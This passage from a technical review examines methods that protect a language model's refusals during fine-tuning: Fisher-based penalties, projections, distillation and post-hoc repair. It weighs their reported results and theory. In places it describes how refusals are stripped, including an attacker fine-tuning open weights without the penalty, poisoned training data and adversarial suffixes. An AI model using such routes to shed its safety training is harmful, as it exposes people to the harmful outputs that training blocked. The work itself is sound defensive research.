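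They then applied the same penalty at other layers, and the results are perhaps the best support for their argument. Fixing the state at layer 2 gave a harmful score of 76.8%, and fixing it at layer 30 still gave 55.9%. The score fell to 5.8% only when they fixed the state at layer 32, the last layer. Later layers can apparently undo what an earlier constraint preserves. Much of safety training concerns the first tokens of an answer, and the penalty acts directly on the state that determines the first one, which helps explain why so few anchors are enough. However, the tests measured harmful answers and task performance, so they would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

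### Who controls the training

EWC, replay and distillation all change how a model is fine-tuned, so they can protect safety training only if the person running the fine-tuning chooses to use them.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service writes the loss function and runs every training step, while the customer supplies the data, which may include harmful examples. The company can add a penalty, mix in safety examples, test the finished model and decline to release it if the attack success rate is too high. Alssum and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Huang, Hu and Liu all assume this arrangement. A customer can still try to overcome the defence by including more harmful examples, so the results at different shares of harmful data matter.

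Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them with their own software. The EWC penalty is a term in the training objective and is not part of the published file, so someone who wants to remove the refusals can omit it. A better Fisher estimate or a larger λ does not prevent this. The same person could also omit DER, LwF and the anchors in *Safety Anchor*.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this harder case, in which the developer can act only before release. Its method simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe afterwards. This training reduced the success of later attacks substantially with some harmful datasets and only slightly with others.

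EWC could still help people who download a model and don't want to make it harmful. Many of them fine-tune on benign data and may not notice that refusals have weakened. A developer could publish Fisher values alongside the weights, but a few hundred safety examples would be a much smaller download and, on the evidence so far, would protect the model better.

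## Do newer methods built on Fisher information do better?

Several newer methods report much better safety than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), but the experiments rarely show how much of the improvement comes from Fisher information. SafeAnchor, which has the largest reported gain, also uses replay and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. Two other methods with "Fisher" in their descriptions compute quantities that have no clear link to refusals.

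### Blocking a few directions

With EWC, fine-tuning can move any weight if the new task pulls hard enough. The method in *SafeAnchor* tries to block movement along a few directions completely and leaves the rest free. (It is unrelated to the similarly named Safety Anchor, in which Lu and colleagues fix a model's last internal state.) It has four steps:

1. The software attaches LoRA factors to the model's attention matrices. For each of 500 safety examples, it computes the gradient of the stored answer's log-probability with respect to those factors. The examples include harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.
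2. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages the results. This gives an empirical Fisher matrix for each pair of factors, including the off-diagonal entries that EWC discards.
3. It finds the matrix's eigenvectors, which are the directions along which the gradients are strongest, and keeps enough of them to account for 90% of the total. They become the columns of a matrix V.
4. At each training step on the new task, it removes the part of the gradient g that lies along those directions:

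g′ = g − VVᵀg

About eight directions were enough to reach 90%, although the two factors for a typical matrix contain 131,072 numbers. After each round of fine-tuning, the software repeats the calculation and merges the new directions with the old ones.

SafeAnchor's correction resembles A-GEM's, except that A-GEM acts only when the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. With a safety gradient of (0, 1), both methods turn a task gradient of (2, −1) into (2, 0). A-GEM leaves (2, 1) unchanged because that step helps safety, but SafeAnchor also turns it into (2, 0).

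Blocking a direction avoids one of EWC's weaknesses. Guo and colleagues found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of a model's safety Fisher matrix about 100-fold in most layers. If λ stayed fixed, EWC's penalty along those directions would shrink by the same factor. A projection blocks a direction completely, however small its eigenvalue, as long as the other eigenvalues are smaller.

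SafeAnchor gives up some of this advantage by adding back a share α of what it removed:

α = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × trace of F)

The trace is the average squared length of the gradients on the safety examples. If the trace is 2 or more, nothing comes back, but if it is 0.2, 90% does. The protection is therefore weakest in layers where these gradients are small, as they are when a model refuses reliably.

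The optimiser can also undo part of the projection. The researchers used AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. For example, the projected gradient (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to the blocked direction (1, 1, 1), but on the first step AdamW scales all three entries to the same size and moves along (1, −1, −1), which is not perpendicular. Unless the software also projects the scaled step, the weights will still move somewhat along the blocked directions.

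### Results after three rounds of fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. They repeated the sequence with five random seeds. Their safety score averages three results:

safety score = (refusal rate + truthfulness + (100 − bias)) / 3

Refusal rate is measured on 200 HarmBench requests. Truthfulness is measured on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, and bias is measured on BBQ, a test for social stereotypes. SafeGrad, also in the table, is a rival method that removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety.

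| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Replay, 10% safety data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor prevented 87% of the fall in the safety score, compared with 18% for EWC, and performance on the new tasks was slightly better. The standard deviations between seeds were one to two points, too small for chance to explain the gap. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score was 82.6 with SafeAnchor and 48.8 with EWC. The order of the three domains made little difference. After two further rounds, on finance and science, Llama's safety score was 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 with ordinary LoRA.

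EWC may again have performed below its best. The researchers recomputed its Fisher values for every domain, but the paper doesn't report λ or which data they used. If they computed the values from the medical examples, for instance, the penalty would have protected medical knowledge instead of refusals.

The composite score makes it hard to tell what happened to refusals. SafeAnchor lost 6.2 points, which could mean that all three results fell by 6.2, or that the refusal rate fell by 18.6 and the other two stayed the same. Ordinary LoRA lost 47.8 points, or 143 across the three results. Even if refusals fell from 100% to zero, that would account for only 100 of them, so the truthfulness and bias scores must have fallen by at least 43 points combined, which is a surprising effect of training on medicine, law and code.

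The starting score is also puzzlingly high. A composite of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2, even if the model refuses every harmful request and shows no bias. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) report a truthfulness score of 37.2 for the same model in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. TruthfulQA has more than one scoring method, which may explain the difference.

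A separate test measured only refusals. The researchers added strings of characters to 100 harmful requests, using an automated search to choose strings meant to make the model comply. SafeAnchor's model still refused 78.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for EWC and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA. The search ran for only 20 steps instead of the full attack's 500, but all the methods faced the same weakened attack. This is the clearest evidence that SafeAnchor preserved refusals and not just the other parts of the composite.

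### Where SafeAnchor's gain comes from

SafeAnchor adds two protections to the projection. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the current round, measured on the safety examples. The Fisher matrix approximates this divergence, but the penalty computes it directly. The second is replay. After each round, SafeAnchor tests the model on harmful requests and trains it briefly on safety examples if refusals have dropped by more than 5%.

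| Version | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| With full projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| With relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| And the KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| And replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |

On these figures, the projection accounts for 93% of the improvement. But the researchers added the parts in a fixed order, which credits the projection, as the first part, with any benefit the later ones could also have provided. They did not test the KL penalty or this form of replay without the projection, so the table doesn't show how much either would have helped alone. Plain replay with 10% safety data and no projection prevented 44% of the fall in the safety score. The KL penalty alone might have prevented more, since Alssum and colleagues found that distillation, a closely related method, prevented most of the damage from benign data by itself.

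Relaxing the projection improved safety by 2.8 points, which is surprising because it allows more movement. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is probably real. One possible explanation is that full projection also blocks steps that would have helped safety, as in the example with (2, 1).

The account of replay is also inconsistent. The researchers set the threshold for replay at 86.8, which is 95% of 91.4, and report that replay brought every model that fell below the threshold back above it. If the score is the composite, the final average could not be 85.2, which is below the threshold. If the score is the refusal rate on 200 requests, as the paper says, it can only change in steps of 0.5, which rules out 91.4 and most of the other values given. This affects only a small part of the gain, since replay ran in just three of 15 rounds, but it is a reason to wait for another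 group to repeat the experiment.

All the training data were benign. Results for SaLoRA suggest that a projection may do much less against poisoned data. SaLoRA keeps LoRA's changes away from safety-related directions in the model's activations, but it does not use a Fisher matrix. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), when 5% of the training examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 94–96% with ordinary LoRA and 84–88% with SaLoRA.

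### Do the strongest directions concern safety?

The small number of directions in SafeAnchor agrees with independent measurements. Guo and colleagues computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix of a model, once on 100 harmful requests with refusals and once on 100 science questions with correct answers. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues for refusals and 27% for science. They estimated that 8 directions were important for refusals and 11 for science.

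So a low-rank Fisher matrix isn't unique to safety. *SafeAnchor* reports a nearly flat spectrum for randomly chosen training data, but the science questions gave a clearly concentrated one. The spectrum for refusals may be more concentrated partly because refusals resemble one another. Answers that begin with "I cannot" would produce similar gradients, whatever the request.

Guo and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in one of the final layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold, while the largest science eigenvalue rose 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning made the final step, from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, more fragile. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. For stored refusals, the empirical Fisher value is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so a model that has begun to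 comply would show larger values for that reason alone. If the probability of not refusing goes from 1% to 3.3%, the value rises 11-fold. This does not explain why the values in the middle layers fell.

The eight strongest directions, which SafeAnchor blocks, could mainly describe how the model writes helpful answers. SafeAnchor's 500 examples include helpful answers to harmless requests, and these answers are usually less predictable than stock refusals. Less predictable answers contribute more to the empirical Fisher value. In the model with a single logit, an answer with a probability of 0.5 contributes 2,500 times as much as one with a probability of 0.99.

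To test whether the benefit depends on the safety examples, a good control would block the eight strongest directions for ordinary text instead. If that preserved refusals equally well, the benefit would not depend on safety examples. Eight random directions would be a poor control, because they would contain only about 0.006% of a gradient's squared length, so blocking them would change almost nothing. SafeAnchor worked nearly as well with 100 safety examples (scoring 83.1) as with 500, but the KL penalty and replay were also active in that test.

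### A Fisher matrix for the new task

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, also use the leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, splits each LoRA update ΔW into two parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

P is the projection onto the leading eigenvectors. Das and colleagues call the first part alignment-critical and penalise it most heavily along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. A second, optional weighting stabilises the other part. Two more terms discourage the parts from changing the same entries or pointing in similar directions.

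The difficulty is the choice of matrix. The main text defines F as the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ, where L is the loss on the new task. For the dimensions to match, ∇L must be the gradient for a single weight matrix, kept in matrix form, so F has one row for each of that matrix's outputs. F shows which directions matter to the new task, and Das and colleagues interpret a large eigenvalue as a sign of task relevance.

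Defined this way, F can identify safety directions only by coincidence. Suppose the new task depends only on one output of a matrix and refusals depend only on another. F then has a positive entry for the first output and zero for the second. AlignGuard-LoRA would label the first as critical to alignment, penalise the model for learning the task, and leave the second unprotected. Computing F on harmful requests and refusals would correct this.

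The researchers offer some evidence of overlap. They report that even small updates along the leading eigenvectors clearly reduced the model's refusals. That would support their choice of directions if equally large updates along other directions reduced refusals less, but the main text contains no such comparison.

They tested the method on Llama 3 with ten language tasks and measured both refusals of harmful requests and the toxicity of the answers. They report up to 50% less deterioration than with ordinary fine-tuning, but this is the best case, not the average. Their ablation adds one component at a time but measures accuracy on the language tasks, so it doesn't show what the Fisher penalty contributes to safety. The penalty might reduce the damage simply by slowing learning of the new task, since gentler training settings also reduced it for Kim, Kwak and colleagues.

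Das and colleagues also claim up to 50% less forgetting of general text. They base this partly on the error of a fitted curve, which fell from 0.48 to 0.31 on scientific papers. But that error measures how closely the curve follows the observed losses, so it could be low even for a model that forgot a great deal, as long as it forgot in a regular way.

### Activations in place of gradients

Hossain and colleagues proposed Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR) as a remedy for the collapse of guard models during harmless fine-tuning. The software keeps a frozen copy of the guard and runs 80 safety prompts through both versions. In each of several layers, it takes 32 directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it penalises the fine-tuned guard for moving along them:

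penalty = Σ wⱼ² (aⱼ now − aⱼ before)²

Here aⱼ is the model's activation along direction j, and wⱼ is what Hossain and colleagues call a Fisher weight. They estimate it as the average of aⱼ² over the safety prompts and then rescale the weights so that their mean is 1.

This calculation uses neither a gradient nor a probability, so it is not Fisher information. A Fisher value for direction j would be the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's answers changes as aⱼ changes. Suppose one activation is always 10 but later layers ignore it, while another is always 0.1 and determines whether the guard refuses. The first gets 10,000 times the weight of the second, although its Fisher value is zero. Hossain and colleagues also report a "Fisher score", a different quantity that divides the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the spread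 within each group.

The table gives refusals out of 20 harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama Guard | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Granite Guardian's recovery to 75% is too large to be chance. Llama Guard's rise from 15% to 25% is only two more refused prompts, and it can't be a restoration because the guard refused just one prompt before fine-tuning. The best evidence for the method comes from the larger test on WildGuard, where the attack success rate was 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with FW-SSR. These rates are consistent with 67 and 14 unsafe answers out of 392. The original guard's rate was 9.2%, so by this measure FW-SSR left WildGuard safer than it was before fine-tuning.

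The weights probably contribute little to those gains. FW-SSR trains a model to match the internal states of its safe predecessor on safety prompts. This is a form of distillation and could work well with equal weights. The weights were equal for the first 50 of about 188 training steps. Hossain and colleagues promise ablations of each component, but the paper contains none.

The paper also calls the penalty's strength, λ, adaptive because it rises when the task conflicts with safety. But the smoothing formula limits each adjustment to 2.5%. λ started at 0.1 and, with one adjustment every 20 steps, could only move within the range 0.08 to 0.125. The paper gives no score for the task that the guards were learning, so we can't tell whether the protection made them worse at it.

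### Setting a limit on the damage

A Fisher matrix could also predict how much a given weight change will harm safety. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, develop this idea in work presented at a machine-learning workshop, ICML's *Continual Adaptation at Scale* (2026). They start from the familiar estimate ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F computed for the behaviour that the developer wants to keep. If the developer sets a limit ε on the damage, the permitted changes are those with

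½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ε

These changes fill an ellipsoid around the old weights that is long in directions that hardly affect safety and short in those that affect it strongly. In the earlier two-weight example, where F = (9, 1), a limit of 0.17 allows the first weight to move by 0.19 on its own and the second by 0.58. The best permitted point for the new task is (0.1, 0.5), the same point EWC reached with λ = 1. Batra and colleagues call the remaining task loss there, 0.53, the alignment tax, meaning the performance a developer must give up to stay within the limit, and they derive a general formula for it.

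The two-weight example shows that changing ε has the same effect as changing λ in EWC, so the ellipsoid does not improve the trade-off between safety and learning. It could still be easier to use, because a limit on KL divergence means the same thing for every customer's task, whereas a λ that worked for one task in *Vaccine* had no effect on another.

The limit is useful only if the estimate is accurate. Batra and colleagues tested the estimate with Llama-3-8B on 30 tasks and found that its predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation in actual damage (R² = 0.991). When they compared a diagonal Fisher estimate with the full matrix, R² was 0.887. This comparison doesn't require storing the full matrix, because the gradients of individual examples are enough to calculate ΔᵀFΔ for a known change Δ.

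An R² of 0.991 is high, but it may partly reflect differences in how far each task moves the weights. If one task moves them ten times as far as another in the same direction, both the quadratic estimate and the ordinary squared distance from the old weights are 100 times as large. Squared distance alone might therefore predict the damage fairly well, without any Fisher information. Comparing the two measures would show how much the Fisher matrix adds.

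Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for damage over successive rounds of fine-tuning. This follows from the estimate if every round moves the weights by the same amount in the same direction, because n rounds then cause n² times the damage of one. The safety losses in *SafeAnchor* were much closer to linear. With ordinary LoRA, the safety score had fallen by a total of 13.1 points after one domain, 29.9 after two and 47.8 after three. The domains may have moved the weights in different directions, and a score with a minimum of zero cannot keep falling quadratically.

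The researchers tested their algorithm on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget facts about fictitious authors. It beat other methods at forgetting the chosen facts, keeping other knowledge and preserving alignment. Making a model forget facts is a different problem from keeping its refusals while it learns a new task.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues let fine-tuning damage the model and then repair it. Their method uses curvature to protect the new task while it makes harmful text less probable. Each repair step is roughly

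Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

The method tries to increase L_harm, the loss on harmful examples. H is the curvature of the loss on the new task, and multiplying by H⁻¹ favours directions that have little effect on that task. If H is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the gradient of L_harm is (1, 1), the step is (0.11, 1), so the repair mostly changes the second weight.

H is related to the Fisher matrix, and the two are similar when a model fits its task data well, but this H describes the new task rather than safety. The researchers estimate H rather than computing it directly. They use L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from how gradients change between steps, and they include some harmful examples in the estimate.

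They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on Dolly and tested them on 382 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary LoRA | SaLoRA | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repair removed nearly all of the damage on plain requests, but it also removed roughly a tenth of the improvement in the models' loss on Dolly. It worked less well when the researchers forced answers to begin with four words or word pieces that were not part of a refusal. The repaired Llama-3.1 then gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

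Bach and colleagues believe the repair works because fine-tuning leaves the model's safety structure intact. Their evidence is that, under LoRA, the losses on harmful text before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of at least 0.99. But the same models' rate of unsafe answers had risen to more than 20%, so the correlation is weak evidence about refusals. It would be 1 even if the loss on every harmful example fell by the same amount.

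Another reason the curvature's contribution is uncertain is that each update in the preprint of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also shrinks all the LoRA weights slightly. Setting these weights to zero would give back the original model, so shrinking them restores some safety without any information about curvature. The models' other skills also moved back toward their original levels, as shrinking would predict. Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 76.4 to 60.2 during fine-tuning and returned to 75.1 after the repair. The main comparison includes neither a run with shrinking alone nor one that follows the gradient of L_harm without H⁻¹.

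A fine-tuned model can also be repaired without estimating curvature. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a method that takes its safety directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base version, as AsFT does, and shrinks the parts of a finished LoRA update that overlap with them. When applied after fine-tuning on harmful data, the method substantially lowered the attack success rate and kept most of what the model had learned.

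## Would exact Fisher information be enough?

An exact Fisher matrix would not be enough to protect safety training, because it accurately describes only the effects of small changes from one set of weights. Fine-tuning can move a model so far that the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ badly underestimates the damage, and the directions that matter for refusals can change during training. Springer and colleagues argue that training also curves towards those directions, even when it starts perpendicular to them. Their proof has a gap, and the repaired result does not apply to training that removes the protected directions from every step.

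### A large change in one refusal

In the model with one refusal logit, a refusal probability of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of about 4.6 and an exact Fisher value of 0.0099. The table compares the true KL divergence with the quadratic formula as the logit falls.

| Fall in the logit | Refusal probability afterwards | True KL divergence | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 0.0070 | 0.0050 |
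| 2 | 93.1% | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 64.5% | 0.39 | 0.079 |
| 6 | 19.7% | 1.55 | 0.18 |

After a fall of 6, the model usually complies, but the formula gives only about a ninth of the true divergence. The reason is that the Fisher value changes as the logit falls. For a fall of d from a starting logit z, the true divergence is

KL = ∫₀ᵈ (d − u) F(z − u) du

The quadratic formula uses the starting value of F, 0.0099, throughout, but F has risen about 25-fold by the time the refusal probability reaches 50%.

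The formula can also overestimate the divergence. If the logit rises by 6, the refusal becomes almost certain and the true divergence is only 0.05, but the formula again gives 0.18. A penalty based on the formula would therefore be more than three times too large for this rise, which strengthens an already firm refusal, and almost nine times too small for an equal fall, which breaks it.

Fine-tuning can cause changes this large. Guo and colleagues' Llama model refused every harmful test request after extra safety training, then complied with 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. If the refusal probability for each request had fallen from 99% to 14.3%, its logit would have dropped by 6.4. The close match that Batra and colleagues reported between predicted and actual damage (R² = 0.991) suggests that gentler fine-tuning may stay within the formula's range. A larger λ helps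 to keep the changes small enough for the formula to hold, but as usual the model then learns less from fine-tuning.

### How training could bend towards unsafe changes

Springer and colleagues, writing in February 2026, begin with a puzzle. Suppose that fine-tuning moved the weights a distance η in a random direction. The average damage would be

η² × trace(F) / 2n

where n is the number of weights. If only a few directions have large Fisher values and n is in the billions, this is close to zero. Benign fine-tuning often does much more damage than that, so its direction can't be random. The researchers' explanation is that the shape of the fine-tuning loss steers the weights towards safety-sensitive directions.

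They assume that the model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, so any change in those answers counts as damage. An appendix uses a weaker assumption, that every small change Δ in the weights causes damage of at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a term proportional to ‖Δ‖³. This still implies that no small change in the weights could improve safety to first order, because a small enough step in that direction would push the damage below this bound. Most real models would probably become somewhat safer with more safety training, so even the weaker assumption is demanding.

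The theory describes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, and ∇g the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The safety subspace consists of the d directions with the largest Fisher values, and P is the projection onto it. The theory then requires three conditions:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: each of the d directions has a Fisher value of at least λ, and the values of all the other directions add up to at most a small number ε.
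2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the safety subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the product ∇g g does have a component there, with ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

(The λ here is an eigenvalue bound, unrelated to the strength of the EWC penalty.)

The product ∇g g is the acceleration of the weights. It shows how their direction of travel changes as training proceeds. After a time t,

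θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + terms of order t³

The first term is nearly harmless because of the initial orthogonality. The second term moves the weights into the safety subspace by a distance of at least about γt²/2, as measured by the Fisher matrix. The damage is half the square of this distance, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

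A model with two weights shows the bending. Both weights start at zero, the refusal logit is z = 4.6 + θ₁, and the fine-tuning loss is θ₁θ₂ − θ₂. Its gradient is (θ₂, θ₁ − 1), which at the start is (0, −1). The first step therefore changes only θ₂ and leaves the refusal alone. With a step size of 0.1, the weights then move as follows:

(0, 0) → (0, 0.1) → (−0.01, 0.2) → (−0.03, 0.301)

Once θ₂ is positive, lowering θ₁ reduces the fine-tuning loss, so θ₁ begins to fall, which lowers the refusal logit. In the limit of very small steps, θ₁ is about −t²/2 early in training.

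Springer and colleagues use the fourth-power law to explain why refusals sometimes disappear suddenly. The law describes damage that starts slowly and then speeds up. But for small t, t⁴ is less than t², so this damage starts more slowly than it would if the gradient had pointed into the safety subspace from the beginning. The theorem also covers only a period near the start of training, and they do not estimate how long that period lasts, so the theorem can't show that fourth-power growth continues until a model stops refusing.

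### A gap in the proof

The researchers combine two results. One says that the weights enter the safety subspace at a rate of t². The other says that the damage is at least the quadratic Fisher cost minus an error term proportional to the cube of the distance travelled. The distance grows in proportion to t, so the combined lower bound is

damage ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

for some constant C. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴. With γ = C = 1 and t = 0.1, the bound is 0.0000125 − 0.001, which is negative. KL divergence can never be negative, so the bound gives no information. It becomes positive only for t above 8, far outside the short period that the theorem covers.

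The fourth power survives a more careful argument. Let v = −g be the initial velocity of the weights and suppose it has exactly zero Fisher cost, so vᵀFv = 0. This quantity is the average of (s·v)², where s is the score, so s·v must be zero for every answer the model could give. The log-probability of each answer then has no first-order change, and its total change is

r ≈ (t²/2)(s·a + vᵀHv)

Here a = ∇g g is the acceleration, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the answer's log-probability.

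The divergence is the average of −r over the old model's answers. It is zero at t = 0 and non-negative if gradient flow runs forwards or backwards from there. A t³ term would be negative on one side, so it must vanish. The t⁴ term follows from the fact that the new probabilities add up to 1. This means that the average of eʳ is 1, and expanding eʳ shows that the average of −r is about half the average of r². Therefore

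KL ≈ (t⁴/8) × average of (s·a + vᵀHv)²

Springer and colleagues' coefficient includes the acceleration but omits vᵀHv, which describes how the refusal logit curves as the weights move. This omitted term can cancel the damage completely. In the two-weight model, suppose that the refusal logit is z = 4.6 + θ₁ + ½θ₂². The Fisher matrix at the start and the curvature coupling are the same as before. Early in training, θ₁ falls by about t²/2, but θ₂ rises to about t, which adds t²/2 back. These changes cancel in z, so the t⁴ coefficient is zero.

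Curvature coupling is neither sufficient nor necessary for damage to grow as t⁴. It isn't necessary because damage can grow this fast even when the weights move in a straight line. If the fine-tuning loss is just −θ₂, θ₁ never changes, but the logit z = 4.6 + θ₁ − ½θ₂² still falls by t²/2.

In practice, vᵀFv will rarely be exactly zero for a gradient v. If it is small but positive, damage starts out as ½t²vᵀFv, and the fourth-power term can overtake this quadratic term only at larger t.

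### What a fixed projection prevents

Springer and colleagues conclude that projecting updates away from the safety subspace gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends training back. That does not follow if the software applies the projection at every step. A plain gradient step with a projection is

θ_new = θ − η(I − P) g(θ)

where η is now the step size. Multiplying the change in the weights by P gives −ηP(I − P)g(θ), which is zero because applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once. The weights therefore never move within the fixed subspace, however strongly the loss curves and however long training lasts.

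In the two-weight model, the projection deletes the first entry of every gradient. The weights go from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), then (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.3). The gradient still develops a component that would lower θ₁, but the projection removes it, so θ₁ stays at zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it describes unconstrained training that starts perpendicular to the safety subspace.

Momentum combines the current gradient with earlier ones. This does not break the guarantee, because a sum of projected gradients stays perpendicular to the subspace. AdamW's rescaling can break it unless the software projects the step after rescaling.

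*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a fixed projection of this kind, but computes it from activations instead of Fisher information. Before fine-tuning, the method records the inputs that certain weight matrices receive on harmful prompts. It then computes one projection for each matrix and applies it to every update to that matrix, so that the matrix should give the same outputs for those inputs. For an individual matrix, this guarantee holds for updates of any size, but it no longer holds exactly if training elsewhere in the model changes the matrix's inputs.

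Turbal, Metevier, Springer and a fourth author (2026) present the theory more cautiously in an abstract listed in June. The February paper called the loss of safety under its conditions "structurally inevitable", but the June abstract describes conditions under which static protection "can fail". It still presents the fourth-power onset as proved. The abstract is listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which refers to a method of attacking language models, so the listing probably pairs the title with the wrong abstract.

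### When the safety subspace rotates

Static protection can fail, but for a different reason. A projection stops the weights from moving in the directions that mattered at the start, but other directions may come to matter later.

Suppose that the refusal logit is

z = 4.6 + θ₁ − 1.5θ₂²

At the starting weights (0, 0), the gradient of the logit is (1, 0), so the exact Fisher matrix protects only θ₁. A projection holds θ₁ at zero while training on the new task raises θ₂ to 2. The logit falls by 6, and the refusal probability drops from 99% to about 20%. The quadratic approximation gives a KL divergence of exactly zero for this change, but the true value is 1.55. At the final weights (0, 2), the gradient of the logit is (1, −6), so the sensitive direction has turned by about 80 degrees.

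Recomputing F during training would reduce the damage. In the table, θ₂ still has to reach 2, but the software recalculates F at equal intervals along the way. Between recalculations, the weights move only perpendicular to the latest sensitive direction, which raises θ₁ and partly compensates for the rise in θ₂.

| Times F is computed | Fall in the refusal logit | Final refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
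| 1 | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 99% |

In this example, the fall is 6 divided by the number of calculations. Calculating the Fisher information more often can make the fall as small as a developer likes, but each new estimate protects the refusals only as they are at that moment and doesn't restore what earlier steps removed.

A fixed projection can still work well over short distances. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a bound on how far a model's outputs depart from a linear approximation around the starting weights. If the total weight change Δ has no first-order effect on the outputs for a set of prompts, their bound implies that

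average squared change in outputs ≤ (β²/3) ‖Δ‖⁴

where β measures how quickly the outputs' gradients change as the weights move. Halving the distance would reduce this limit 16-fold. A developer who projects out all the directions that matter to first order therefore gets useful protection from small updates, though β is hard to know for a large model.

Springer and colleagues also put a limit on the rotation of the safety subspace. Let L be the fastest rate at which F changes with distance, and let Λ be the gap between the smallest Fisher value inside the subspace and the largest one outside it. Then

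change in the projection P ≤ 2L ‖Δ‖ / Λ

So rotation is slow when the important directions stand out clearly from the rest. This is an upper limit on the speed of rotation, and it does not show that any rotation takes place. In their appendix, rotation only weakens the lower bound on damage, and the fourth-power result holds only if curvature coupling is strong enough to outweigh the effect of rotation.

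### Measured rotation in language models

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found evidence that the internal representation of refusal does rotate during fine-tuning. They subtracted a model's average activation on 112 harmless prompts from its average on 112 harmful ones, and compared the direction of this difference before and after three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. The cosine similarity was 0.737 for Mistral-7B and 0.891 for Llama-3-8B, or rotations of about 43 and 27 degrees.

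But the amount of rotation predicted safety poorly. On Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 52.1% to 69.6%. Adding stored refusals to the training data rotated the direction slightly further, to a cosine of 0.718, but lowered the rate to 1.0%. Training the model to match its original logits almost preserved the direction, with a cosine of 0.976, but the rate was still 46.7%.

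Refusals can also stop depending on the measured direction. Deleting it from the original Llama model's activations removed 69% of refusals. After training with stored refusals, the researchers measured the direction again, and deleting the new version removed only 6% of refusals. A method that protected one direction throughout training might have ended up protecting something the model no longer relied on much.

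These are directions in activations, while a Fisher matrix describes directions in weights, and the two could rotate by different amounts. The results make it plausible that a Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning would go out of date, but they don't show how soon.

### The cost of updating F

Updating F frequently adds a lot of computation. Suppose that each training step uses 16 examples and each estimate of F uses 500 safety examples. Updating F every 100 steps would add about 31% to the number of example gradients. Updating it at every step would add about 31 times as many gradients as the fine-tuning itself needs. Finding the leading directions would take further computation.

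Even occasional updates may be worthwhile. *SafeAnchor* reports a safety score of 85.2 with one update per domain, each taking about 12 minutes, compared with 80.1 without updates.

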